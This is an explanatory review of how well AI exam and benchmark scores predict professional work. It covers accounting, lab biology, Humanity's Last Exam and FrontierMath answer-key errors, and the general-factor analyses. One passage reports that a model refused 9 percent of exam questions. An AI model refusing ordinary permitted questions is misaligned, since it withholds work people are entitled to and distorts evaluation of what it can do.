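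### Laboratory biology

Laboratory work is a harder test of whether a model can help someone, because the person needs manual skill as well as information. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether that ability would help people do laboratory work.

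In a trial of laboratory work, 5.2 percent of novices with access to models from mid-2025 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with access and five without. The trial was too small to show that the models made people worse or to rule out a real benefit. But the results do rule out the idea that a model with expert-level test scores turns most novices into competent laboratory workers.

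The paper gives two reasons why written tests might mislead here. The tests leave out hands-on skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. They also don't show whether a novice would ask the right questions or could apply the answers during a long piece of work. The second reason is close to what went wrong for Bean and colleagues' participants. The result applies to the models of mid-2025. A stronger model might be better at getting the necessary details from a novice, but it still could not give them hands-on skill.

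### Accounting: the test with a human comparison

Accounting shows most clearly how exam results and performance at work have changed over time. An earlier study cited in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 averaged 85.1 percent across four professional accounting exams in 2023, with worked examples in its prompt. The 2026 paper's own benchmark, from the finance software company Ramp and Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks and supplies data, is closer to the job.

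Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped build ten fictional companies, with records as they stood at the end of a month. A model gets a short request like one a colleague might send, such as to reconcile two sets of records. It has to find the relevant files, 7.5 per task on average, and work out the method itself. The experts planted contradictions in the files. Another model marks the result against a list of requirements, 13.7 on average. In a sample, its marks matched the majority view of three human experts on 97.1 percent of the requirements.

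Claude Fable 5 did best among nine models in July 2026, meeting 56.4 percent of the requirements. Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5 percent. Even with eight attempts at each task, no model produced a completely correct result on more than 21.5 percent of tasks, and none was completely correct in all eight attempts on more than 2.6 percent.

The contrast with exam scores arises partly because an exam gives credit for each correct answer, while one wrong balance makes a whole set of accounts wrong. If a model meets each of 14 requirements 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all of them only 49 percent of the time (0.95¹⁴). But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models met little more than half of the individual requirements. For the three best models, reasoning errors made up between 59 and 79 percent of the failures that the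 researchers classified. A harness built for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 points on average.

Exam results were also a poor guide to which model would do well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the German medical licensing exams, and its predecessor came first at CFA Level I, but Gemini 3.1 Pro finished eighth of nine on the accounting tasks. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the exams and tasks cover different fields and the models had different settings.

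These scores had no human comparison until Mercor published one in October 2026. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, did simplified versions of four tasks from the benchmark. They averaged about 37 percent, with scores on individual attempts ranging from zero to about 90 percent. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in less than ten minutes.

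All 12 accountants had passed their licensing exam, so a licensed accountant can also do badly on a realistic-looking work task. Without their scores, a reader might have taken any score below 90 percent as proof that a model was unfit for the job. The 56.4 percent on the full benchmark is hard to interpret because the accountants did not attempt those harder tasks.

*AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants* provides weaker evidence about accountants than its title suggests. Overlooking a single number could ruin most of a score because the hidden requirements depended on one another. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score only 30 percent and a mid-level one 55 percent. Participants had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company's books, which a real employee would know from the previous month. Barton himself points out that the tasks tested what models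 are best at, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out dealing with clients.

Claude's perfect record is also limited evidence of its ability. A model that was right 86 percent of the time on these tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20, and repeated attempts at four tasks are little evidence of how it would do on a different one.

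Still, models improved quickly on the October tasks. GPT-4o, which is newer than the model that had done so well on accounting exams, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 overtook the average accountant in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69 percent that summer, and several models now score at or near 100 percent. On this evidence, models took about two years to go from good exam results to matching licensed accountants on a simplified version of the work. The 2023 exam scores were a poor guide to what models could do at the time, though a rather better guide to what they would later be able to do.

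### Accountants who use AI

Mercor planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the comparison because the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied the question in real firms. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that their findings challenge the idea that AI will simply replace accountants.

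The software in the study sorts transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies. Accountants who used it supported more clients each week and, according to MIT Sloan, moved about 8.5 percent of their time from data entry to work such as communication and quality checks. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* adds that they closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and that their ledgers had 12 percent more detail, with no loss of quality.

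These gains are modest compared with a model doing a three-hour task in ten minutes, but they come from people doing their actual jobs. They are harder to interpret than results from a randomised trial, because firms that adopt new software early may be better organised in other ways, which could account for some of the faster closing. The tools also include checks and rules designed for bookkeeping, so the results do not show what an accountant would gain from a general chatbot.

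Accountants may benefit more than Bean and colleagues' participants because they can recognise a wrong answer. An accountant usually knows whether a suggested code for a transaction makes sense, while a patient usually can't tell whether a list of possible illnesses does.

### Law and other office work

For law, there is less evidence about practice than the bar exam results might suggest. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), also from Mercor, gives models tasks based on the work of an associate at a large law firm, a primary care doctor, a management consultant and an investment banking associate. GPT-5 scored highest across the four jobs, with 67.0 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 64.3 percent. General models released a few months later got around 90 percent of bar-style multiple-choice questions right. The index and the bar-style questions use different scales, so the 20-odd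 points between the scores do not measure a gap between exam and work performance. The index also tests models on their own, so it doesn't show whether a lawyer works better with one.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more jobs and compares models with people directly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks that represented their work in 44 occupations. Other experts then compared a model's finished document with a professional's, without knowing which was which. By October 2025, the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate. More reasoning, more context and better supporting software also raised scores.

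*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, seems to contradict this. It has about 1,500 tasks from projects that practitioners had already completed, in 55 kinds of work from manufacturing to finance. Sun told FrontierNews.ai that the group wanted to check predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

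The tasks are large. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race would qualify, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out, combine the images and match the colours. Just applying a colour filter to a video would be too small. Each model worked on a virtual computer for up to five hours per task, and checks, most of them automatic, decided whether the result was right.

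On the 152 public tasks, the best combination of model and software was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which passed 24.0 percent. Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 22.0 percent. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1 percent of the easiest group of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. The difficulty groups seem to reflect how well current models do, so a score near zero on the hardest group is less surprising.

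The two benchmarks' results can both be right because the benchmarks define success differently. In GDPval, a model succeeds when an expert likes its document at least as much as a colleague's, which may contain mistakes. In the Berkeley study, a single failed check can prevent a pass. GPT-5.5 earned an average of 64.7 percent of the available marks on the easiest tasks, far more than its pass rate suggests. The published Berkeley results don't include a group of professionals who did the tasks under the same conditions, and the accountants' 37 percent is a reason not to assume that they would all have passed.

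Sun and colleagues examined unsuccessful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters of the problems came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. Such models do well on tests of specialist knowledge, so the exams and the job likely require different kinds. An engineering exam tests whether someone knows which material will withstand a given load, while the job also requires knowing which program the firm uses for the drawing and what the workshop will reject. About a third of the public tasks mainly needed software with a graphical interface, but the models often wrote their own scripts instead of using it.

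### Whether the gap is closing

The Berkeley results include some evidence of rapid progress, but it depends on the harness, the software around the model. The table gives overall pass rates for two successive OpenAI models in three harnesses. OpenClaw is a general agent program, and ALE-Claw is the researchers' simplified version of it.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% |
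| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The pass rate more than triples in one generation in the first row but barely changes in the last. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 already had much of the ability but Codex did not bring it out. The study also tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so today's best models would probably score higher than its June 2026 results.

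The main evidence that exam scores predict ability at work comes from accounting and GDPval. In both, models were clearly worse than professionals at first, but came close to them or surpassed them a few years after passing the relevant exams. In the tasks where this happened, the files contain all the necessary information, the request is clear, and the model produces a finished document. Exam questions share these features on a smaller scale, which may be why progress on exams carried over to these tasks.

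Progress is harder to see when the model has to get information from a person, such as a patient who does not know which symptoms matter, or when the work is physical. But the two randomised trials of people using models, in medical advice and laboratory biology, tested models from 2025 or earlier. They are good evidence that high test scores did not guarantee useful help at the time, though they do not show whether the latest models would fail in the same way.

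Barton adds that the gap is hard to track because benchmark makers keep making tasks harder so that models will fail some of them. A single task can now take a team of experts tens of hours to build. These tasks become less like anything one person would do at work, so a model's score can stay low even while the model takes over more of the ordinary job.

### Work that somebody has to check

A model can be useful long before anyone trusts it. Suppose that a professional needs time T to do a task and time C to check a model's attempt, and that the model is right with probability p. If the professional catches every error and redoes the failed tasks from scratch, the average time per task is

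C + (1 − p) × T

which is less than T whenever p is greater than C / T. If a task takes an hour and checking takes 20 minutes, a model only has to be right more than a third of the time to save work. If checking takes 50 minutes, it has to be right more than five times in six. This favours tasks such as matching transactions, where errors are quick to spot, over legal research, where checking a citation can mean reading the whole case.

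The formula assumes that people catch every error. The studies of doctors give reason to doubt this, because the doctors often failed to tell good advice from bad. A wrong answer loses one mark in the Polish and German medical exams, or any other, but a wrong dose or a missed filing deadline can do harm that far outweighs the time saved on the tasks that went well.

Work that no one checks must meet a much higher standard, which neither exams nor most work benchmarks measure. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of office and professional tasks, including GDPval, and finds that only AutomationBench has a safety component. AutomationBench gives models 600 business workflows, with misleading records planted among them, and checks whether the final state of the system follows the company's rules. On the full accounting benchmark, even the most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got about one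 task in forty entirely right on all eight attempts. A firm could still use the model for first drafts, but an accountant would need to check the books before closing them.

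## Do exams written to be hard for machines show more?

By early 2025, leading models scored over 90 percent on the 57-subject benchmark MMLU, which left little room to measure improvement. At that level, faulty questions can account for many of the remaining errors. Researchers therefore wrote new exams that current models would fail. These exams can distinguish between strong models again, but how researchers chose the questions affects what the scores mean.

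### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these tests. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the company Scale AI organised it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in over a hundred subjects, including classics, chess and ballet. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options.

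The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They selected questions in four steps:

1. The contributor submits a question with its answer and a detailed explanation.
2. Several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, try to answer it. An exact-answer question goes forward only if they all fail. A multiple-choice question may go forward if one model succeeds, since that model may have guessed.
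3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggest improvements.
4. The organisers and trained reviewers choose the final questions.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. After releasing the exam, the organisers rewarded people for reporting errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, and kept a separate private set to check whether developers had tuned models to the public one.

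### Why the first scores were so low

Adversarial selection means keeping only questions that current models get wrong. This lowers those models' scores whatever their ability, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 300 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 500 right, so its average score is 40 percent. The filter removes every question the model answers correctly on its first attempt, which means the 300 easy questions and about 100 of the 200 uncertain ones. On a second attempt at the remaining 600, the model gets about 50 right, or 8 percent, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

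o1, one of the models in the filter, scored 8.0 percent on the full exam. o3-mini, which was not in the filter, scored 13.4 percent on the questions without images, compared with 7.8 percent for o1. Some of o3-mini's lead may have come from not having had its own correct answers removed. But Grok 2 was not in the filter either and scored only 3.2 percent, so the filter evidently also caught questions that other models found hard. Because the first scores were artificially low, the later rise overstates how much the models improved.

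Selection also affects the exam's findings about confidence. The models had to state how confident they were in each answer, and they were often very confident when wrong. Phan and colleagues treat this as a sign that models fail to recognise their limits. But a model that is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence will still look badly overconfident on a set made up mainly of questions it got wrong. The exam therefore probably exaggerates how overconfident the models were in general.

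### How quickly scores rose

Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's own results with 38.3 percent, according to 전's *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (2026). Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4 percent by 12 February, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By September, Claude Opus 5.5 had 61.4 percent on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page.

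These scores come from different evaluators, whose rules affect the results. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6 percent in February 2025, when models working alone scored about 9 percent. However, Fortune (2025) notes that the agent could do research for up to half an hour before answering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent even though it refused 9 percent of the questions. Its standing in independent tests depended on whether the evaluators counted refusals as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

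Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the research-level problems. The model can run short programs, and it submits a final answer that evaluators can check against a key.

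The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved eight of 48 problems over two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The technology news outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Two of the 43 problems are public, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains, and solving 40 of the other 41 would give a score of 97.6 percent.

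The FrontierMath results show no sign that OpenAI's models gained an unfair advantage from the company's access to the benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5 Pro solved only 3 of those 28 (11 percent), compared with 5 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (25 percent). If Epoch withheld the same problems from OpenAI in the corrected set, Astra's near-perfect score also means that it solved all or all but one of them.

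GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with answers designed to be hard to look up, is close to saturation too. OpenAI reports 96 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. Its main index instead includes HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.

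In late October results on HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The article attributes the wider gap between open-weight and closed models on the new index partly to its use of private questions. Private questions cannot explain the gap on HLE-Diamond, because Artificial Analysis doesn't list that benchmark's questions as private.

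### When the answer key is wrong

Very hard questions are hard to check. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if this would take more than five minutes. Selecting questions that models get wrong makes the problem worse, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the faulty question passes the filter.

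A small share of wrong keys can therefore become a large one. About 19 percent of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam got past the models. Suppose that each attempt was a separate question, that 3 percent of them had wrong keys, and that no model ever gave the wrong answer in the key. All the faulty questions would pass, and they would make up about 16 percent of those that reached the reviewers:

0.03 / 0.19 ≈ 0.16

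In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several experts examined each question and its author could reply. The experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts would disagree with 15.4 percent of answers across the whole public exam.

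Some of the disagreement comes from the subject matter, so a disputed answer is not necessarily wrong. Contributors sometimes drew on their own unpublished experiments, which an outside expert can't easily check. In other cases, the expected answer was only the most plausible of the options.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and accepted 668 unchanged. Of the other 1,832, it revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the faults were in the explanations, which do not affect a model's score, so 1,832 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or its answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

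Leaving out the unsettled questions may also make the revised exam easier. Zhai and colleagues relied partly on models' answers to judge which questions were sound, so a valid question that no model could solve was probably more likely to end up unsettled. They revised questions only in mathematics, the sciences, biomedicine and computing, where experts can reliably agree on a correction, so omitting the unsettled ones also shifts the exam towards subjects where answers are easy to verify.

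A simple formula shows how wrong keys distort a score. Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and w how often it gives the wrong answer in the key. Its score is then

S = (1 − e) × a + e × w

A model that answers every question correctly still loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong. If all of the disputed 15.4 percent of answers in the key to Humanity's Last Exam were wrong, that model would score 84.6 percent. A much higher score would suggest that a model had memorised the key.

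Wrong answer keys account for a larger share of lost marks as models improve. On the same assumption, they would account for about 40 percent of the marks Claude Opus 5.5 lost, but only about 17 percent of those o1 lost. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4 percent would correspond to about 73 percent on the sound questions (0.614 / 0.846). Wrong keys also reduce the measured gap between a strong model and a weak one.

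Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For one of them, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch released a version in June that addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

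In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If a model could not have earned credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was 62 percent. The corrections still explain very little of the rise from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent, because the earlier score amounts to two or three problems, which would be less than 10 percent of the 31 that needed no change.

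### What a high score shows

According to Phan and colleagues, high accuracy on their exam would show that a model has knowledge at the forefront of science and performs at an expert level on closed questions with verifiable answers. They say this would not by itself suggest that the model could do research autonomously or was AGI, since the exam doesn't test open-ended research or creative problem-solving.

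A model's total is also difficult to compare with a person's, because nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects and so there is no natural reference group. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reviews, in which experts disputed about 15 percent of the answers.

The fast rise in scores could mean that models' abilities are growing broadly. But these exams contain only closed questions with checkable answers, where feedback is reliable, so the rise could also mean that current training works best on questions of that kind.

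The breadth of Humanity's Last Exam favours the first explanation. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the questions, so even if Claude Opus 5.5 had answered all of those correctly, it would still have needed about a third of the others to reach 61.4 percent. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) objects that developers optimise models for leaderboards, much as students cram for an exam. Cramming could have raised scores on the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but it poorly explains success on FrontierMath problems the developer had never seen.

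The second explanation better accounts for where progress has been uneven. On the Tokyo entrance exams, for example, ChatGPT got a perfect score in mathematics but wrote poor history essays. Such a large gap within one set of exams would be surprising if ability were growing at the same rate everywhere. A fast rise in scores on closed questions is therefore weak evidence of equally fast progress on work that is hard to mark.

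However, checkable work extends well beyond exams. The accounting tasks on which Claude Opus 5 beat licensed accountants also had detailed marking requirements. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. That problem had no answer key, but a computer could check the reasoning. Training on checkable problems may therefore produce useful new results, even if it helps less with historical essays.

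Kelly and colleagues also tested models on tasks that people find easy, which helps fill the gap in human exams that Davis identified. Their 544 prompts come in groups of four related tasks. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed every time across related tasks, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Occasional, scattered errors would produce much of this drop, since a model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts would succeed on all four about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Of the remaining mistakes, 73 percent involved visual perception, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

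## Do high scores in many subjects show one general ability?

By 2026, leading models scored well above the pass mark in medicine, finance and law. When a person does well in so many subjects, we usually conclude that they are clever in general. Research on human testing partly supports this conclusion, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The pattern is even stronger in models, but it may have a different cause.

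### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, even when the tests were quite different. He proposed that a single hidden variable, general intelligence or g, was responsible. The average correlation between people's scores across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

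Factor analysis is a way of finding a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many tests. The table shows invented scores for five candidates.

| Candidate | Law | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 80 |

A simple version of the analysis has five steps:

1. Put all the tests on the same scale, so that each has the same average and spread.
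2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Here it is 0.5 for all three pairs.
3. Check that all the correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold.
4. Find the weighted total that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible, called the first principal component. The three tests get equal weights here, so E ranks highest and A lowest.
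5. Shuffle the scores within each test and repeat the analysis many times. Keep only the dimensions that explain more variation in the real scores than in the shuffled ones.

When k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k = (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. In the same table, the common factor would account for 50 percent of the variance. In principal component analysis, the first component would account for a third of the variance even if three tests were unrelated. Percentages from studies with different methods and numbers of tests are therefore only roughly comparable. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

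*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without one. Suppose people have 20 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 10 of them at random. Two tests will share five skills on average, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books.

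The general factor is useful whichever explanation is right. Krakauer cites evidence that different sets of tests produce nearly the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95, and that this factor predicts education and job performance.

### Models in place of people

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same analysis to the results of 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. The three factors represented comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word, and together explained 82 percent of the variance.

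Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on next-word prediction, which a single general ability would not explain. However, 29 models are very few for analyzing 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The law school admission test had only a moderate link to the reasoning factor in one version of the analysis and no clear link to any factor in another.

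Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models selected from a public leaderboard of nearly 3,900. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but the statistical model that included them did not work.

They combined questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy into one score, and questions on clinical knowledge, medical genetics and two related subjects into another. The correlation between the two scores was 0.98. When a law score follows a medical score this closely, we can learn almost nothing from it about legal ability in particular. Freiesleben's predictions about related abilities are meant to detect this problem.

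Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests used. Half of the tests for models had at least 300 questions, and longer tests contain less random error, which allows higher correlations. Still, the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also included no tests of spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor.

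Later studies also found a strong first dimension. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75 percent of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same percentage for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. That paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026) analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of mostly reasoning puzzles.

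| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share, by the largest of five factors |
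| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

### Whether models are becoming more specialised

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 as developers have begun to specialise. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance in five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven released between April and September 2024.

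Seven models are too few to establish such a change. If two tests have a correlation of 0.7 among seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.95. The later models also averaged 80 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier ones. As scores approach the maximum, models' scores differ less, and correlations tend to fall even if no model has specialised. Krakauer gives an even lower figure of 64 percent for reasoning models, but it comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second dimension statistically.

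He also subtracted the general component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. For example, the correlation between school arithmetic problems and graduate science questions was −0.80. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

Most of those negative correlations follow from the method. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general component, so subtracting it leaves five remainders for each model that add up to about zero. If one is positive, others have to be negative. When K remainders add up to zero and vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about

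−1 / (K − 1) = −1 / 4 = −0.25

and Krakauer reports an average of −0.24. Which pairs remain positive is more informative, because the method does not determine that. Competition mathematics went with graduate science, and school arithmetic went with short programming tasks. This suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one, though again from a small sample.

### Correlations that come from size

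Scores in different subjects can rise together without any shared ability. Among children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), could play the same role as age. If larger models learn more law and more medicine, their scores in both subjects will rise together even if knowing law doesn't help them answer medical questions.

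Model size explains only part of the correlation among the 19 sets of puzzles in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which averaged 0.64. Size alone could produce that average if each set had a correlation of 0.8 with size, because two sets with nothing else in common would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. But size explained at most 52 percent of the variation in any set, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72. After the analysis removed the effect of size, the average correlation among the sets was still 0.48.

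The paper nevertheless describes the general factor as an illusion created by model size. In its simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. The paper then added the number of parameters to the analysis and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores level off near the bottom and the top. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. With the curve alone, they accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve broke up the dominant factor and adding model size made almost no difference.

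Other evidence also suggests that size is only part of the explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general score, so it explained about 29 percent of the variation (0.54²). When Krakauer removed a different common cause, the tendency of newer models to be better at everything, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all the correlations remained positive.

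The correlations that remain could come from how developers build models. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of internet text and adopt each other's training methods. Models with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. None of these studies controls for all of these influences.

A defender of the general factor can answer that an improvement is real whatever caused it. If better schooling improved a child's reading, arithmetic and reasoning, we would not call the improvement an illusion, and a larger model's gains in law, medicine and programming are just as real. The objection is stronger against the idea of a single underlying mechanism, because a developer could break the link between subjects by changing the training data. If a model were trained on far more law and no medicine, its bar exam score would probably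 be a poor guide to its medical knowledge.

### Differences between models and the range of one model

Suppose an engineer measures the speed of 50 cars on dry roads, wet roads and gravel. The cars that are fastest on one surface are also fastest on the others, and a single factor explains 90 percent of the variance in speed. These results give the engineer a good way to rank the cars, but they don't show whether any of the cars can cross a lake.

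A general factor in exam scores has the same limitation. It means that models which do better than others on one test usually do better on the other tests in the analysis, but it does not show how well any model would do on a different kind of task, such as physical work or learning a job over several months.

The strength of the factor also does not measure how capable the models are. If every model's score fell by 20 points, the correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac found their strong general factor in a group of models that averaged only 18 percent on school arithmetic problems. They point out that a general factor appears in people at every level of ability, so finding one does not show that a test-taker has reached a human level. They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

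If every model got full marks in every subject, there would be no differences to correlate, so the general factor would disappear even though the models would be more capable than ever. Even if the decline Krakauer describes is real, it would not mean that individual models had become less general.

### Predicting scores on other tests

A general dimension is more valuable if it can predict scores on tests left out of the analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tested this 19 times, each time leaving out one set of puzzles and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. It used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the omitted set to estimate how those abilities related to scores on that set, then predicted the highest 20 percent.

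| Prediction based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Abilities from the paper's own method | 1.16 |
| Abilities from principal components | 1.47 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.56 |

Both kinds of ability estimate predicted the missing scores better than model size did on all 19 sets, which shows that a model's results on other tests contain useful information that its size does not. The difference between the two kinds of estimate could easily be chance (p = 0.64), so the experiment does not show that the paper's method is better. Both methods used five dimensions, so the result supports a small number of common abilities more clearly than a single one.

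The paper also describes earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, who summarised the results of 77 models on seven benchmarks. One component explained about 80 percent of the variance. With three components, they could predict stronger models' performance on more complex tasks from the results of weaker models.

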